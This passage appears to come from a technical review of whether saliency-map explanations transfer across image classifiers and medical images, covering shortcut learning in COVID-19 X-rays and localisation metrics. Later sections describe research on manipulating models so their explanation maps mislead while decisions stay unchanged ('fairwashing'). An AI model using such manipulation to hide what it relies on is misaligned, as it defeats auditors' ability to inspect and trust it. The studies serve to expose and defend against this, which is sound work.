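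The targets include cars, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and digits, but no dataset of bird species or medical images. Yoshikawa and colleagues made Kernel SHAP maps for each target classifier and used them only for scoring. The rank correlation measures how similarly two maps order the patches, from −1 to 1. Top-patch agreement is the share of images on which both maps rank the same patch highest, and chance agreement is about 2%. The table gives scores before and after adding the vector. The last column uses a control vector trained on mismatched maps, which is described below.

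| Target | Accuracy (%) | Rank correlation | Top-patch agreement (%) | Same, mismatched maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 72.9 → 70.2 | −0.195 → 0.249 | 0.4 → 16.9 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 → 97.6 | −0.124 → 0.172 | 1.2 → 7.2 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.7 → 87.8 | −0.105 → 0.143 | 1.1 → 9.9 | 6.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 77.8 → 76.9 | −0.103 → 0.141 | 1.1 → 4.8 | 3.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 98.6 → 98.6 | −0.066 → 0.143 | 1.5 → 7.2 | 5.0 |
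| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.9 → 98.9 | −0.187 → 0.307 | 0.3 → 36.6 | 21.9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 89.5 → 90.0 | −0.258 → 0.230 | 0.5 → 7.5 | 8.7 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 95.7 → 95.5 | −0.057 → 0.175 | 1.7 → 10.4 | 7.4 |
| STL-10 (objects) | 97.9 → 97.8 | −0.149 → 0.236 | 1.1 → 13.3 | 4.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.4 → 97.4 | −0.222 → 0.241 | 0.3 → 17.8 | 12.4 |

Accuracy hardly changes except on Cars, and the maps agree better with the references on every dataset. The agreement is still modest, partly because the references are noisy. When Kernel SHAP was run again on the same classifier with 500 new random sets, it matched the first run's ten highest patches less well than the transferred maps did. But it matched the single highest patch better than the transferred maps did once it used more than about 300 sets.

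The low starting point also makes the method look better than it is. Before the transfer, the patch values are worse than random because they tend to rank the important patches low. Reversing their sign would raise the average rank correlation from −0.147 to 0.147 without any training or source dataset, while the transfer raises it to 0.204. On MNIST, the reversed values would score 0.258, which is higher than the transferred map. Yoshikawa and colleagues don't include this baseline, but it would be a good one because much of the gain in rank correlation may come from correcting the sign.

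Results were similar with a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, and Grad-CAM maps as references. Averaged over ten targets, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.8% and the rank correlation rose from −0.069 to 0.117. Training on each target's own reference maps gave an only slightly higher correlation, 0.123.

### Which pairs of datasets failed

In a separate experiment, Yoshikawa and colleagues tested every ordered pair of eight datasets as source and target, 56 pairs in total. Seven of the datasets are those in the table above other than CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and the eighth is SUN397, a large collection of varied scenes. The error between the maps fell in all 56 pairs, and 55 kept at least 90% of the target model's accuracy. The exception was the transfer from handwritten digits to cars, which kept 79%. Between the two digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN, the maps improved substantially and accuracy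 held steady or rose.

A lower error doesn't always mean a useful map. For two standardised maps with correlation $r$, the squared error averaged over patches is

$$E^2=2(1-r),$$

so a drop of 0.02 in $E^2$ raises the correlation by only 0.01. That is roughly what EuroSAT achieved as a source, with an average drop of 0.022 over its seven targets. SUN397 achieved 0.391, or a gain of about 0.2 in correlation. Transfer from EuroSAT therefore mostly failed, even though it left the classifiers intact and every pair counts as an improvement.

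The success of a transfer is only partly predictable. With ImageNet as the source, a regression on six measurements of the models and of target images without explanations predicted the drop in squared error on held-out targets. The correlation was 0.92, but there were only ten targets. None of the 40 versions tested worked for source datasets left out of the fitting, so a clinic could not use the regression to decide whether a vector from a new source would suit its X-rays.

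### What has been transferred

The class score depends on $v$ and the map depends on the final patch vectors, so the map is an extra output that does not affect the score. The map can improve while the classifier still relies on the same features, whether they are plumage or thistles.

As a control, Yoshikawa and colleagues trained a copy of CLIP on the ImageNet maps alone, with no classification loss. It classified between 0.3% and 11% of the target images correctly, but with the target's captions its maps reached an average rank correlation of 0.177, compared with 0.200 for the transferred models on the same datasets. A network can evidently learn to predict where a classifier's evidence will be without being able to classify the image.

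Some of that skill doesn't depend on the image. For the control in the table's last column, they shuffled the reference maps so that each ImageNet photograph got another photograph's map, then retrained the source model. A model trained this way does best by always outputting the average map, which for ImageNet is probably a blob near the centre. The resulting vector recovered 96% of the gain in rank correlation but only 57% of the gain in top-patch agreement. A random vector of the same length recovered almost nothing. So the transferred vector mostly encodes a general tendency to put saliency in certain places, plus a smaller part that depends on the image and matters most for the top patch.

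A map can agree with a reference without being faithful to the model, so Yoshikawa and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They masked the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of patches and averaged the drop in the probability that the transferred model gave its correct predictions. Over the ten targets, the drop averaged 56 points with the model's own maps, 48 with Kernel SHAP on the same model, and 25 with random maps. Across this and three similar measures, the model's own maps matched or beat Kernel SHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons and beat random maps in all 40.

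That is good evidence that the maps mark patches the model responds to, at least under masking. But the training references came from hiding patches, so the test is close to what the network was trained to do. The result also barely depends on which model a map explains. Kernel SHAP maps of the target classifier before the addition caused an average drop of 47 points in the new model, almost the same as maps computed for the new model itself. This is most likely because both models depend on much the same patches, which fits the idea that the transfer added a readout and left the prediction mostly unchanged. Running the same test on the model with the mismatched-map vector would show how much of the 56 points a generic map can produce.

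Yoshikawa and colleagues also tested images in which the relevant region is known, placing a handwritten digit and a small picture of a garment at random positions on one canvas. They tuned one CLIP model to name the digit and another to name the garment, then added the same ImageNet vector to both. In the garment model, 92% of the highest-ranked patches fell on the garment, compared with 22% expected by chance. In the digit model, 57% fell on the digit, compared with 15% expected by chance. Without the vector, the shares were about 5% for the garment and 1% for the digit. Because the positions were random, the models could not have achieved these results by always highlighting the centre of the image.

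The digit model's maps are still partly wrong, or at least misleading. They put 42.5% of the highest-ranked patches on the garment, nearly twice the chance rate, although the model classifies digits with 99% accuracy and the garment is irrelevant to the task. Replacing the garment and measuring the digit score would show whether the model responds to it. The experiment also doesn't establish why the two models' maps differ, because the models have different captions as well as different weights. A patch that looks like a shoe matches the caption "shoe" whatever the classifier uses. If the vector mainly improves CLIP's ability to locate the object in the caption, the map for a goldfinch classifier that relies on thistles would highlight the goldfinch.

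### The Transferable Vision Explainer

Another method transfers the explanation without changing the classifier. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *TVE*, train a separate network, the Transferable Vision Explainer, for one frozen encoder. For each patch $z$, it predicts two embeddings. One, $g_z$, is what the encoder would output if only that patch and its neighbours were visible, and the other, $h_z$, is what it would output if they were hidden. Any classifier on that encoder, such as a linear probe, turns the two embeddings into probabilities for class $y$, and the patch's importance is

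$$\phi_z=\log p_y(g_z)-\log p_y(h_z).$$

If the beak's neighbourhood alone gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.6, and the rest of the picture gives it 0.2, the beak patch scores $\log 3\approx1.1$. The explainer is trained on ImageNet without any task's labels. The formula includes the probe's weights, so the map for a probe that relies on thistles should highlight thistles if the predicted embeddings are accurate. Yoshikawa and colleagues' method doesn't directly cover such probes, because it uses fixed caption embeddings as the classifier.

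Wang and colleagues tested three transformers on cats and dogs, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, whose subjects are familiar from ImageNet. On Imagenette with a ViT-Base, masking images according to TVE's maps lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for ViT-Shapley, an explainer they had also trained on ImageNet. When they used a general ImageNet classifier in the formula instead of the task's own, the drop was 0.29. This change made no difference for the other two transformers on Imagenette, and it increased the drop from 0.30 to 0.32 for one of them on CIFAR-10. So a map can do well on pictures with one obvious object without describing the particular classifier.

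Yoshikawa and colleagues compared their method with TVE's public version, which uses a different encoder from CLIP. They trained a linear probe on that encoder for each target, and TVE explained these probes rather than the tuned CLIP classifiers. The probes averaged 77.9% accuracy, or 81.7% with the most favourable settings, compared with 91.4% for the tuned classifiers. On Cars, the probe reached only 37.9% with the usual settings.

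This makes the faithfulness scores incomparable. On traffic signs, masking lowered the probe's confidence by 0.42 with TVE's maps and 0.20 with random ones, while it lowered the transferred CLIP model's confidence by 0.89 and 0.29. Confidence that starts lower has less room to fall, and the two tests used different patch sizes (196 patches per image for TVE and 49 for CLIP). Yoshikawa and colleagues therefore don't rank the methods by faithfulness. They report that TVE beat random maps in 37 of 40 comparisons, and otherwise compare accuracy, speed and size. The accuracy gap comes from the encoders and their tuning, so it isn't evidence against TVE's explanation method.

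TVE can also explain models whose encoder has been tuned. Wang and colleagues tuned a whole ViT-Base on Imagenette and on cats and dogs, and the explainer they had trained for the original encoder remained competitive with one they adapted to the tuned one. A fair comparison with weight addition would train TVE for CLIP's encoder and have both methods explain the same tuned classifier on the same patches. Even then, weight addition would slightly alter the model being explained, while TVE would not, which matters if a clinic has already validated its classifier.

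## Medical images with regions outlined by experts

Yoshikawa and colleagues tested weight addition on ten datasets, none of which include medical images. Such images are probably the hardest test for any method meant to produce cleaner maps. A goldfinch often fills much of its photograph, but a small tumour may take up less than one per cent of a scan, so a clean map can miss the tumour and still highlight something nearby. One chest X-ray can show several abnormalities, and the map for one of them may highlight another. Hospitals also add marks to their images, such as letters for the left or right side of the body. If one hospital supplies most of the sick patients in a dataset, the style of its lettering predicts the disease.

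### The COVID-19 shortcut that a change of hospital exposed

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such systems to find out what the networks had learned. Like the published systems, theirs used positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 X-rays made at a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sets of images therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

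The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Performance also dropped when DeGrave and colleagues trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler models did no better. One was a linear probe, a logistic regression on the frozen features of a network trained on ImageNet, and its performance dropped at least as much at new hospitals. A clinic that trains a probe on an encoder tuned with AFT runs the same risk, because a printed letter is a large feature and AFT's objective doesn't train the encoder to ignore it.

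Saliency maps helped to find the cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left and right markers, arrows that someone had drawn on the image, the image edges and the outline of the heart. The researchers then edited X-rays to test two of these suspicions, and established that the networks relied on both features. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose with the marker style more common among positives. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top border of the image, which imitates a difference in how patients were positioned, also raised the odds.

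Testing a network on images from a new hospital can still fail to expose a shortcut. Patient positioning differed between positives and negatives in both the American and the Spanish data, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This estimate is rough because they infer it from the half of the performance that disappeared plus an unknown share of the rest. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a later paper, cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically usable models, and warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

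### Adversarial training on skin lesions in 2020

Well before AFT, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) used adversarial training to clean up explanation maps for medical images in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*. From HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions, they took equal numbers of melanomas, ordinary moles and benign keratoses, with 2,400 photographs for training and 897 for testing. They trained one ResNet-18 on the original photographs and others on adversarially altered versions, with various limits on the total Euclidean size of the change. All the models started from ImageNet weights. The adversarial training used the skin photographs, with their diagnoses as labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether tuning on ImageNet carries over to skin images.

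The simple gradients of the adversarially trained networks looked sharper and fell mostly inside the lesion. For one melanoma, integrated gradients highlighted the areas where the colour varied, which is common in melanoma, and Margeloiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network may have learned robust medical features. The method itself could also explain the highlighting, because integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient at each pixel by the difference between that pixel and a baseline image. Colour variation can therefore appear in the map even if the gradient is the same across the lesion.

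They judged every map by eye and showed maps only for photographs that the network had classified correctly. They thought the existing scores were unsuitable for adversarially trained networks because those scores depend on altering the input. The pointing game would have avoided this problem because it requires an outline of the lesion but doesn't alter the input.

Some maps highlighted hairs or dark patches, and networks that differed only in their random seed gave visibly different maps of the same lesion. In one example, the map mostly highlighted hairs at a weak perturbation limit and the lesion at stronger ones. Grad-CAM maps looked coherent at a limit of 1.5 and occlusion maps at 4.5, but neither looked coherent at most other settings. The researchers suggest that each image may have its own best limit. Choosing the limit by how good the map looks would give a plausible map almost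 regardless of which parts of the image the network uses.

Adversarial training also reduced accuracy. To recover some of it, Margeloiu and colleagues froze the early layers of a robust network and retuned the later ones in the standard way, with a small learning rate of 0.00001. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the number of layers they retuned. Retuning the last three of the five groups of layers raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, but it remained below the standard network's. After retuning, the gradient maps looked less noisy to the researchers than those of the fully robust network. They conjecture that gradient maps are coherent because the early layers are robust.

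The smallest version of this retuning changes only the final linear layer, so it is a linear probe on a frozen robust encoder. Its result fits the finding that AFT's simple gradients stay fairly clean under a new probe, but the encoder had already learned from these skin photographs. With such a small learning rate, the later layers may also have stayed close to their robust weights. If so, the early layers are not necessarily responsible for the result.

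### Four starting points and four kinds of medical image

Most medical networks start from weights learned on ordinary photographs, and the way a network learned those weights can affect the maps it later produces. Earlier work had found that the self-supervised method DINO improves attention maps on natural images. Chung and colleagues tested whether it also does so on medical images. They took four copies of a ViT-B/16. One had random weights, and the other three were pretrained on ImageNet, one with labels, one with DINO, and one with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. They trained each copy on four medical datasets and asked medical experts to draw boxes around the diseased region in 50 images from each dataset.

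The table shows pointing-game hits, followed by box overlap, for the maps designed for transformers. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Random weights | ImageNet labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | 54 / 33 | 54 / 55 | 86 / 63 | 98 / 73 |
| Breast tumours (MRI) | 12 / 3 | 28 / 8 | 40 / 8 | 36 / 8 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | 72 / 34 | 92 / 61 | 90 / 48 | 80 / 62 |
| Bone X-rays | 34 / 20 | 94 / 56 | 86 / 52 | 68 / 39 |

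DINO's advantage on natural images doesn't reliably transfer to medical images. DINO had the most hits on tumours, but MAE led on polyps and pretraining on ImageNet labels did best on bones. Each image counts for two percentage points, so the gap between 40% and 36% is only two images and could be chance, but the gap between 94% and 68% on bones is too large for that. MAE had the highest accuracy on bones (82%, against 81% for labels), so higher accuracy again didn't mean better localisation.

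The low overlap on breast tumours is partly a product of the measure. Chung and colleagues keep the 5% of pixels with the highest values, draw the tightest box around them, and compare it with the expert's box. In a 224 by 224 image, 5% is about 2,509 pixels. If the expert's box is 20 pixels on a side, it covers 400, and even a map that surrounds it perfectly can't overlap by more than

$$\frac{400}{2509}\approx 16\%.$$

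An overlap of 8% could therefore be half the maximum possible for a small tumour but a very poor result for a large one. A single stray pixel in a corner can also stretch the map's box across the whole image.

Grad-CAM hit only 0 to 12% of breast tumours in this comparison. Its results were more favourable in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025), which compared it with gradient-weighted attention rollout on blood cells and breast ultrasound. The study used deletion curves and insertion curves, which are made by adding pixels to a blank or blurred image, most salient first. DINO with Grad-CAM performed best on both datasets. On blood cells, its deletion area was 0.27 and its insertion area 0.75, compared with 0.60 and 0.44 for a ViT pretrained with labels.

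Their figures don't support their claim that Grad-CAM beat rollout on every architecture. For Swin, another kind of transformer, Grad-CAM was worse than rollout on blood cells by both measures. The networks differed in size as well as pretraining, and curves from different networks partly reflect how sensitive each network is to blanked pixels. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because DINO was also the starting point with which Grad-CAM found the most polyps and bone abnormalities in Chung and colleagues' results.

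### Boxes as ground truth

The experts' boxes for the oesophagus and bone images often included large areas that were not diseased, which inflates the scores. Chung and colleagues therefore recommend pixel-level outlines instead.

A tighter outline solves only part of the problem. Chung and colleagues drew boxes only on diseased images, because a healthy image has no lesion to box. A pointing game therefore can't test explanations of why a model calls a patient healthy, and it would miss a network that does so because of a hospital's lettering on the image. A network may also have found a valid sign that the expert didn't mark. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with experts may favor the wrong explanation method, mainly because of spurious correlations. If the network uses a shortcut, a method that correctly shows the shortcut scores lower than one that highlights the lesion.

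### A separate map for each finding

A chest X-ray can show several findings, so each finding needs its own outline. Suppose an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and a lung nodule, and training rewards the model for placing its saliency inside any marked region. The nodule score could depend on the heart without penalty. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, prevent this by comparing each finding's map only with the boxes for that finding.

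They compute a Grad-CAM map for every finding present in the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and set values below 0.5 to zero. Write $G_i$ for what remains at position $i$, and let $M_i$ be 1 inside the finding's boxes and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is the share of saliency outside:

$$\ell=1-\frac{\sum_i G_iM_i}{\sum_i G_i}.$$

If a map has values of 1.0 and 0.8 inside the box and 0.6 and 0.4 outside, the 0.4 drops out and the penalty is $1-1.8/2.4=0.25$. Unlike the relevance-guided losses that push every part of an object towards high relevance, this penalty lets the model use any part of the box. Faruqui and Dubey chose this because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. They average the penalties within each finding and then across findings, so that common findings don't dominate, and add the result to the classification loss with a weight $\alpha$.

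The data are 15,000 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, on which radiologists marked 14 kinds of abnormality. Where several radiologists drew boxes for the same finding, the mask covers the area inside any of the boxes, so disagreement between radiologists enlarges the target. The table shows results in per cent for training without the penalty and with $\alpha=1$. Micro-F1 pools all yes-or-no decisions and balances missed findings against false alarms.

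| Network | Saliency inside the boxes | Micro-F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0 → 62.5 | 69.0 → 69.2 | 63.5 → 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2 → 55.1 | 61.7 → 65.4 | 50.6 → 57.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0 → 40.3 | 63.2 → 61.8 | 53.9 → 53.5 |
| Swin-B | 9.5 → 57.0 | 68.3 → 69.9 | 62.1 → 66.6 |

The penalty changed the saliency maps greatly but the classification scores only slightly. The weakest setting, $\alpha=0.1$, produced most of the change in the maps, putting 42% to 55% of the saliency inside the boxes. The penalty helped least with findings much smaller than a Grad-CAM cell. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration once, so the smaller differences in classification scores could be due to chance.

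All the test images came from VinDr-CXR, and the paper reports no test on X-rays from another source. If a network had relied on a shortcut that also works on the test images, losing that shortcut should have lowered its classification score. The scores mostly held steady or rose, so either the networks had not relied much on shortcuts, or they still relied on them and the maps no longer showed it.

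The second could still happen under this design, in several ways. In the two ViTs, the map covers only the patch vectors entering the last block. By then, the classification token already contains information from the whole image, including any lettering, and the map omits the influence that information has through the token. The penalty also applies only where the finding is present, so nothing discourages a network from using a marker to rule out a disease. Faruqui and Dubey say that better alignment doesn't establish causal faithfulness, and they used Grad-CAM for both training and scoring.

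### Everyday training images and radiology questions

In *Saliency-R1*, whose first author also led the work on AFT, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about images in words. They tuned it on about 8,000 questions. The images included photographs, charts and documents, each with a box around the region needed for the answer. During reinforcement learning, the model received a higher reward when more of its saliency fell inside the box. On held-out questions of the same kind, the share of saliency inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, and pointing-game hits rose from 24.5% to 38.6%.

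On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images used to test generalisation to medicine, the tuned model scored 75.4 and the original 73.1. The test scored only the answers, not the saliency maps, so it doesn't show whether the model used the right part of a scan. The improvement may not come from the saliency reward, because the tuned model had also trained on about 273,000 worked examples of reasoning. The medical comparison includes no version that had this training without the reward.

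A direct test of transfer would be to tune a model on ordinary photographs and then score its maps against outlined lesions. Gong, Hu and colleagues used suitable training data but did not score maps on medical images. Chung and colleagues did, but only after training every network on those images. AFT includes medical pictures without scores, and its accuracy on tumour tissue was at chance.

### Masks can change accuracy without correcting the maps

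Viviano and colleagues tested the assumption behind all this work, that a model with better maps should also generalise better. They began with artificial images whose class depends on whether they contain one cross or two. In the training images, a small box in the bottom left or right corner also predicts the class perfectly, but in the test images each corner indicates the opposite class. An ordinary ResNet-18 learned to rely on the box and ranked every pair of test images from different classes in the wrong order, giving an AUC of zero.

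They compared several ways of using masks of the crosses. Two methods penalise gradients outside the mask. Another, which they call ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises the change in the network's internal vector $o$:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{shuffled}})-o(x)\big\|_2 .$$

ActDiff penalizes the network's response to a change in the image, whereas the gradient penalties act on a map. It should also suit linear probes, because if changing the background hardly changes $o$, it also hardly changes the score of any probe whose weight vector has length one.

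All these methods moved the maps away from the corner box, and test performance improved. But in a simpler control, a network trained only on the shuffled images classified the full test images well even though its maps still highlighted the box, so good performance did not require maps that avoid the box. This network had no chance to learn what the box meant, but its training had not made it insensitive to boxes in the corner.

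Viviano and colleagues combined open X-ray datasets so that a disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the X-ray, then changed that correlation in the test images. Across ten random seeds per method, they measured how well simple gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion maps overlapped with the experts' masks. Overlap was closely correlated with generalisation on the artificial images but not on the X-rays, although training with masks did improve generalisation.

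Training with the masks may have redirected the networks to the right anatomy, but the maps may have been too noisy to show it. Using three kinds of map makes this less likely, but ruling it out would require changing the background and measuring the score. Either way, someone who has only the map can't use its overlap with the mask to predict how the model will do at another hospital.

Viviano and colleagues' suggestion that some causes of poor generalisation have no location is easy to illustrate. Suppose a model adds up brightness inside the outlined region $R$, which contains $n$ pixels:

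$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i\in R}x_i-0.5 .$$

A healthy lung with an average brightness of 0.45 scores −0.05, so the model classifies it as healthy. If another hospital's software makes every image 20% brighter, the same lung has a brightness of 0.54 and a score of 0.04, so the model classifies it as diseased. In both cases the gradient is zero everywhere outside $R$, so the map would get a perfect localisation score even though the diagnosis depended on the software.

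Later work found shortcuts of this kind in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with networks designed to detect particular shortcuts. In COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, image sharpness and contrast differed between patients with and without the disease. The other three collections, compiled by medical professionals, showed no such difference. One of these was BIMCV. DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish set combined positive images from BIMCV with negatives from another collection, and networks still failed to generalise. Passing a check for sharpness and contrast therefore doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

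*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a similar case from Bassi and Attux, who used one network to outline the lungs and another to classify them. The heat maps agreed with areas that radiologists considered potentially important, but the experiments still revealed a dataset bias. Faruqui and Dubey's results also fit the pattern, since their maps improved far more than their classifiers did, but testing on the same dataset provides little evidence about generalisation.

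A named concept may describe a shortcut better than a heat map if the shortcut has no location. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) convert the output of a frozen medical encoder into scores for concepts such as "solid component", which a linear classifier uses to make a diagnosis. They change a few concept scores until a wrong prediction becomes right, then retrain the classifier on the corrected examples. On ovarian ultrasound images from outside the training distribution, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, or about eight more correct predictions out of 644 images, and the AUC stayed at 0.839. The edits show how the classifier uses a concept score, but they don't change the image, so they can't show whether the encoder based that score on the tumour or on something else in the scan.

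## What a transfer test must show before it supports a claim about reliance

Testing whether an encoder relies on a tumour in an image requires changing the tumour and measuring how the score changes. Most work on cleaner saliency maps doesn't do this and reports only how the maps look. The claim that a tuned encoder's explanations transfer to birds or X-rays could mean any of four things.

| Claim about the new images | Evidence it needs |
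|---|---|
| The maps look better | Localisation scores on randomly drawn images, compared with chance |
| The maps are more faithful to the tuned model | Edits to image regions whose effects match the maps more closely than before tuning |
| The tuned model relies more on the object | Edits to object and background whose effects differ between the original and tuned models |
| A new probe on the tuned encoder relies more on the object | The same edits, measured on probes trained with the new labels on both encoders |

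None of these claims follows from the one above it. Training can make a map tidier by moving it away from the features the model uses, so a better-looking map may be less faithful. A map can also become more faithful while the model's reliance stays the same, as in Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST experiment, where ordinary and robust networks both relied on the digit but only the robust networks' maps showed it. And even if zero-shot CLIP comes to rely more on the bird, a linear probe may not, because the probe has its own weights and will use thistles if they predict the species in its training photographs.

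Poor maps also do not refute the claims about reliance, because a model may come to rely more on the object while its gradient maps stay as noisy as before.

### Training can change the maps and leave the behaviour alone

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers to give misleading maps on purpose. One version of their loss was

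$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1d\,\|M(x_i)-m\|^2,$$

where $M(x_i)$ is the saliency map of image $x_i$, $d$ is the number of values in it, and $m$ is a fixed map that marks only the frame of the picture. With a ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM, 97.3% of 10,000 validation images met their criterion for a fooled map, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. Another version swapped the maps of two classes. In pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire engine, a VGG19's map for "elephant" moved to the fire engine about 95% of the time, though the same trick almost never worked on a DenseNet121.

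They also checked whether the network itself had changed. They took a DenseNet121 they had trained to hide its most salient pixels, and removed pixels in different orders. Removing the original map's top-ranked pixels hurt the original and manipulated networks almost equally. Removing the new map's top-ranked pixels did less damage than removing pixels at random. So the manipulated network still seemed to use the old regions, and its new maps were wrong.

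Adversarial training doesn't prevent this. Heo and colleagues manipulated an adversarially trained ResNet-50 while continuing its adversarial training, and its Grad-CAM maps moved to the frame as well. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. A VGG19 lost about 10 points of top-5 accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why the maps are so easy to change. Training determines a classifier's output only on images like those in the data, which vary in far fewer directions than there are pixel values. In the other directions, the gradient can be almost anything. They prove that for any classifier with bounded gradients and any target map, another classifier exists that gives the same output on every realistic image but has a gradient map close to the target. After rescaling,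 the mean squared error between the two maps is at most $d/D$, where $d$ is the number of directions in which the data vary and $D$ is the number of pixel values. If photographs with 150,528 pixel values varied in 1,000 directions, the bound would be below 0.007.

They illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income. Everyone in the data pays 40% of their income in tax, so the quantity $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is always zero. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision.

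| Weights | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 |
| Either model, after projection | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The manipulated model appears to rely on financial information, although it discriminates by gender exactly as much as before. As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. The last row shows that this part is identical for the two models. They obtained similar results with image classifiers, which they trained to produce maps shaped like the number 42 while accuracy changed by about 0.2%.

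AFT trains on a penalty closely related to the gradient map, though it wasn't designed to mislead anyone. If Srinivas and colleagues are right, AFT mainly removes sensitivity to changes that don't occur in real photographs, which would clean up the map and leave most decisions about real photographs unchanged. One could test this by projecting the original CLIP's gradients as Anders and colleagues suggest and checking whether they then look like the tuned encoder's. However, Anders and colleagues needed about 48 hours on four graphics cards to estimate the directions for this projection on CIFAR-10 alone, and they say that doing it for ImageNet would be challenging and take a lot of computation.

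Edited photographs should look as much like real ones as possible, because an edit that produces an impossible image can suggest a difference in reliance that never affects a real decision. In the loan example, raising an applicant's income while leaving their taxes unchanged barely affects the original model's output but greatly changes the manipulated model's, even though the two models agree on every real applicant.

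### Equally accurate models with opposite maps

Maps can also differ this much when nobody has manipulated them. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) studied maps made by treating each patch vector of a vision transformer as if it were the classification token and computing a class score from it. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained CLIP to output maps of this kind. For dozens of pretrained models, Schaffer and colleagues counted how often patches on the object scored higher, on average, than patches on the background.

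| Model | Images where the object scores higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 classifier | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/16 classifier, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 classifier | 92.2% |
| DeiT-S/16 classifier | 1.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. The classifiers with inverted maps were still accurate, so the inversion doesn't indicate a bad classifier. CLIP's 2% also explains why its patch values ranked the important patches low before Yoshikawa and colleagues' transfer.

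To show that equally accurate models can produce different maps, Schaffer and colleagues built a toy transformer with one adjustable number, $\alpha$, in its attention layer. For every $\alpha>0$ and every $\alpha\le-1$, they could choose the other weights so that the network computed the best possible classifier, always with the same class scores. Any loss that depends only on those scores is therefore the same for all these networks. But with a positive $\alpha$, the map scored the object's patches higher than the background on average, and with a negative one it scored them lower. In small transformers trained on artificial images, changing only the random seed sometimes changed which kind of map emerged. The researchers didn't test gradient maps, so the result doesn't apply directly to AFT's simple gradients, but it's a strong reason to repeat any comparison of maps with several seeds.

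### Randomising the weights

A common check on saliency maps is whether they depend on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two ways to test this. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compares the map with the original at each step. The second trains another network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps barely differ, the method can't be explaining what the network learned.

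Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Whether integrated gradients pass depends on how the tester compares the maps. With several blocks of the network randomised, the bird was still visible in the map, and the map's absolute values still ranked the pixels in a similar order. But the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

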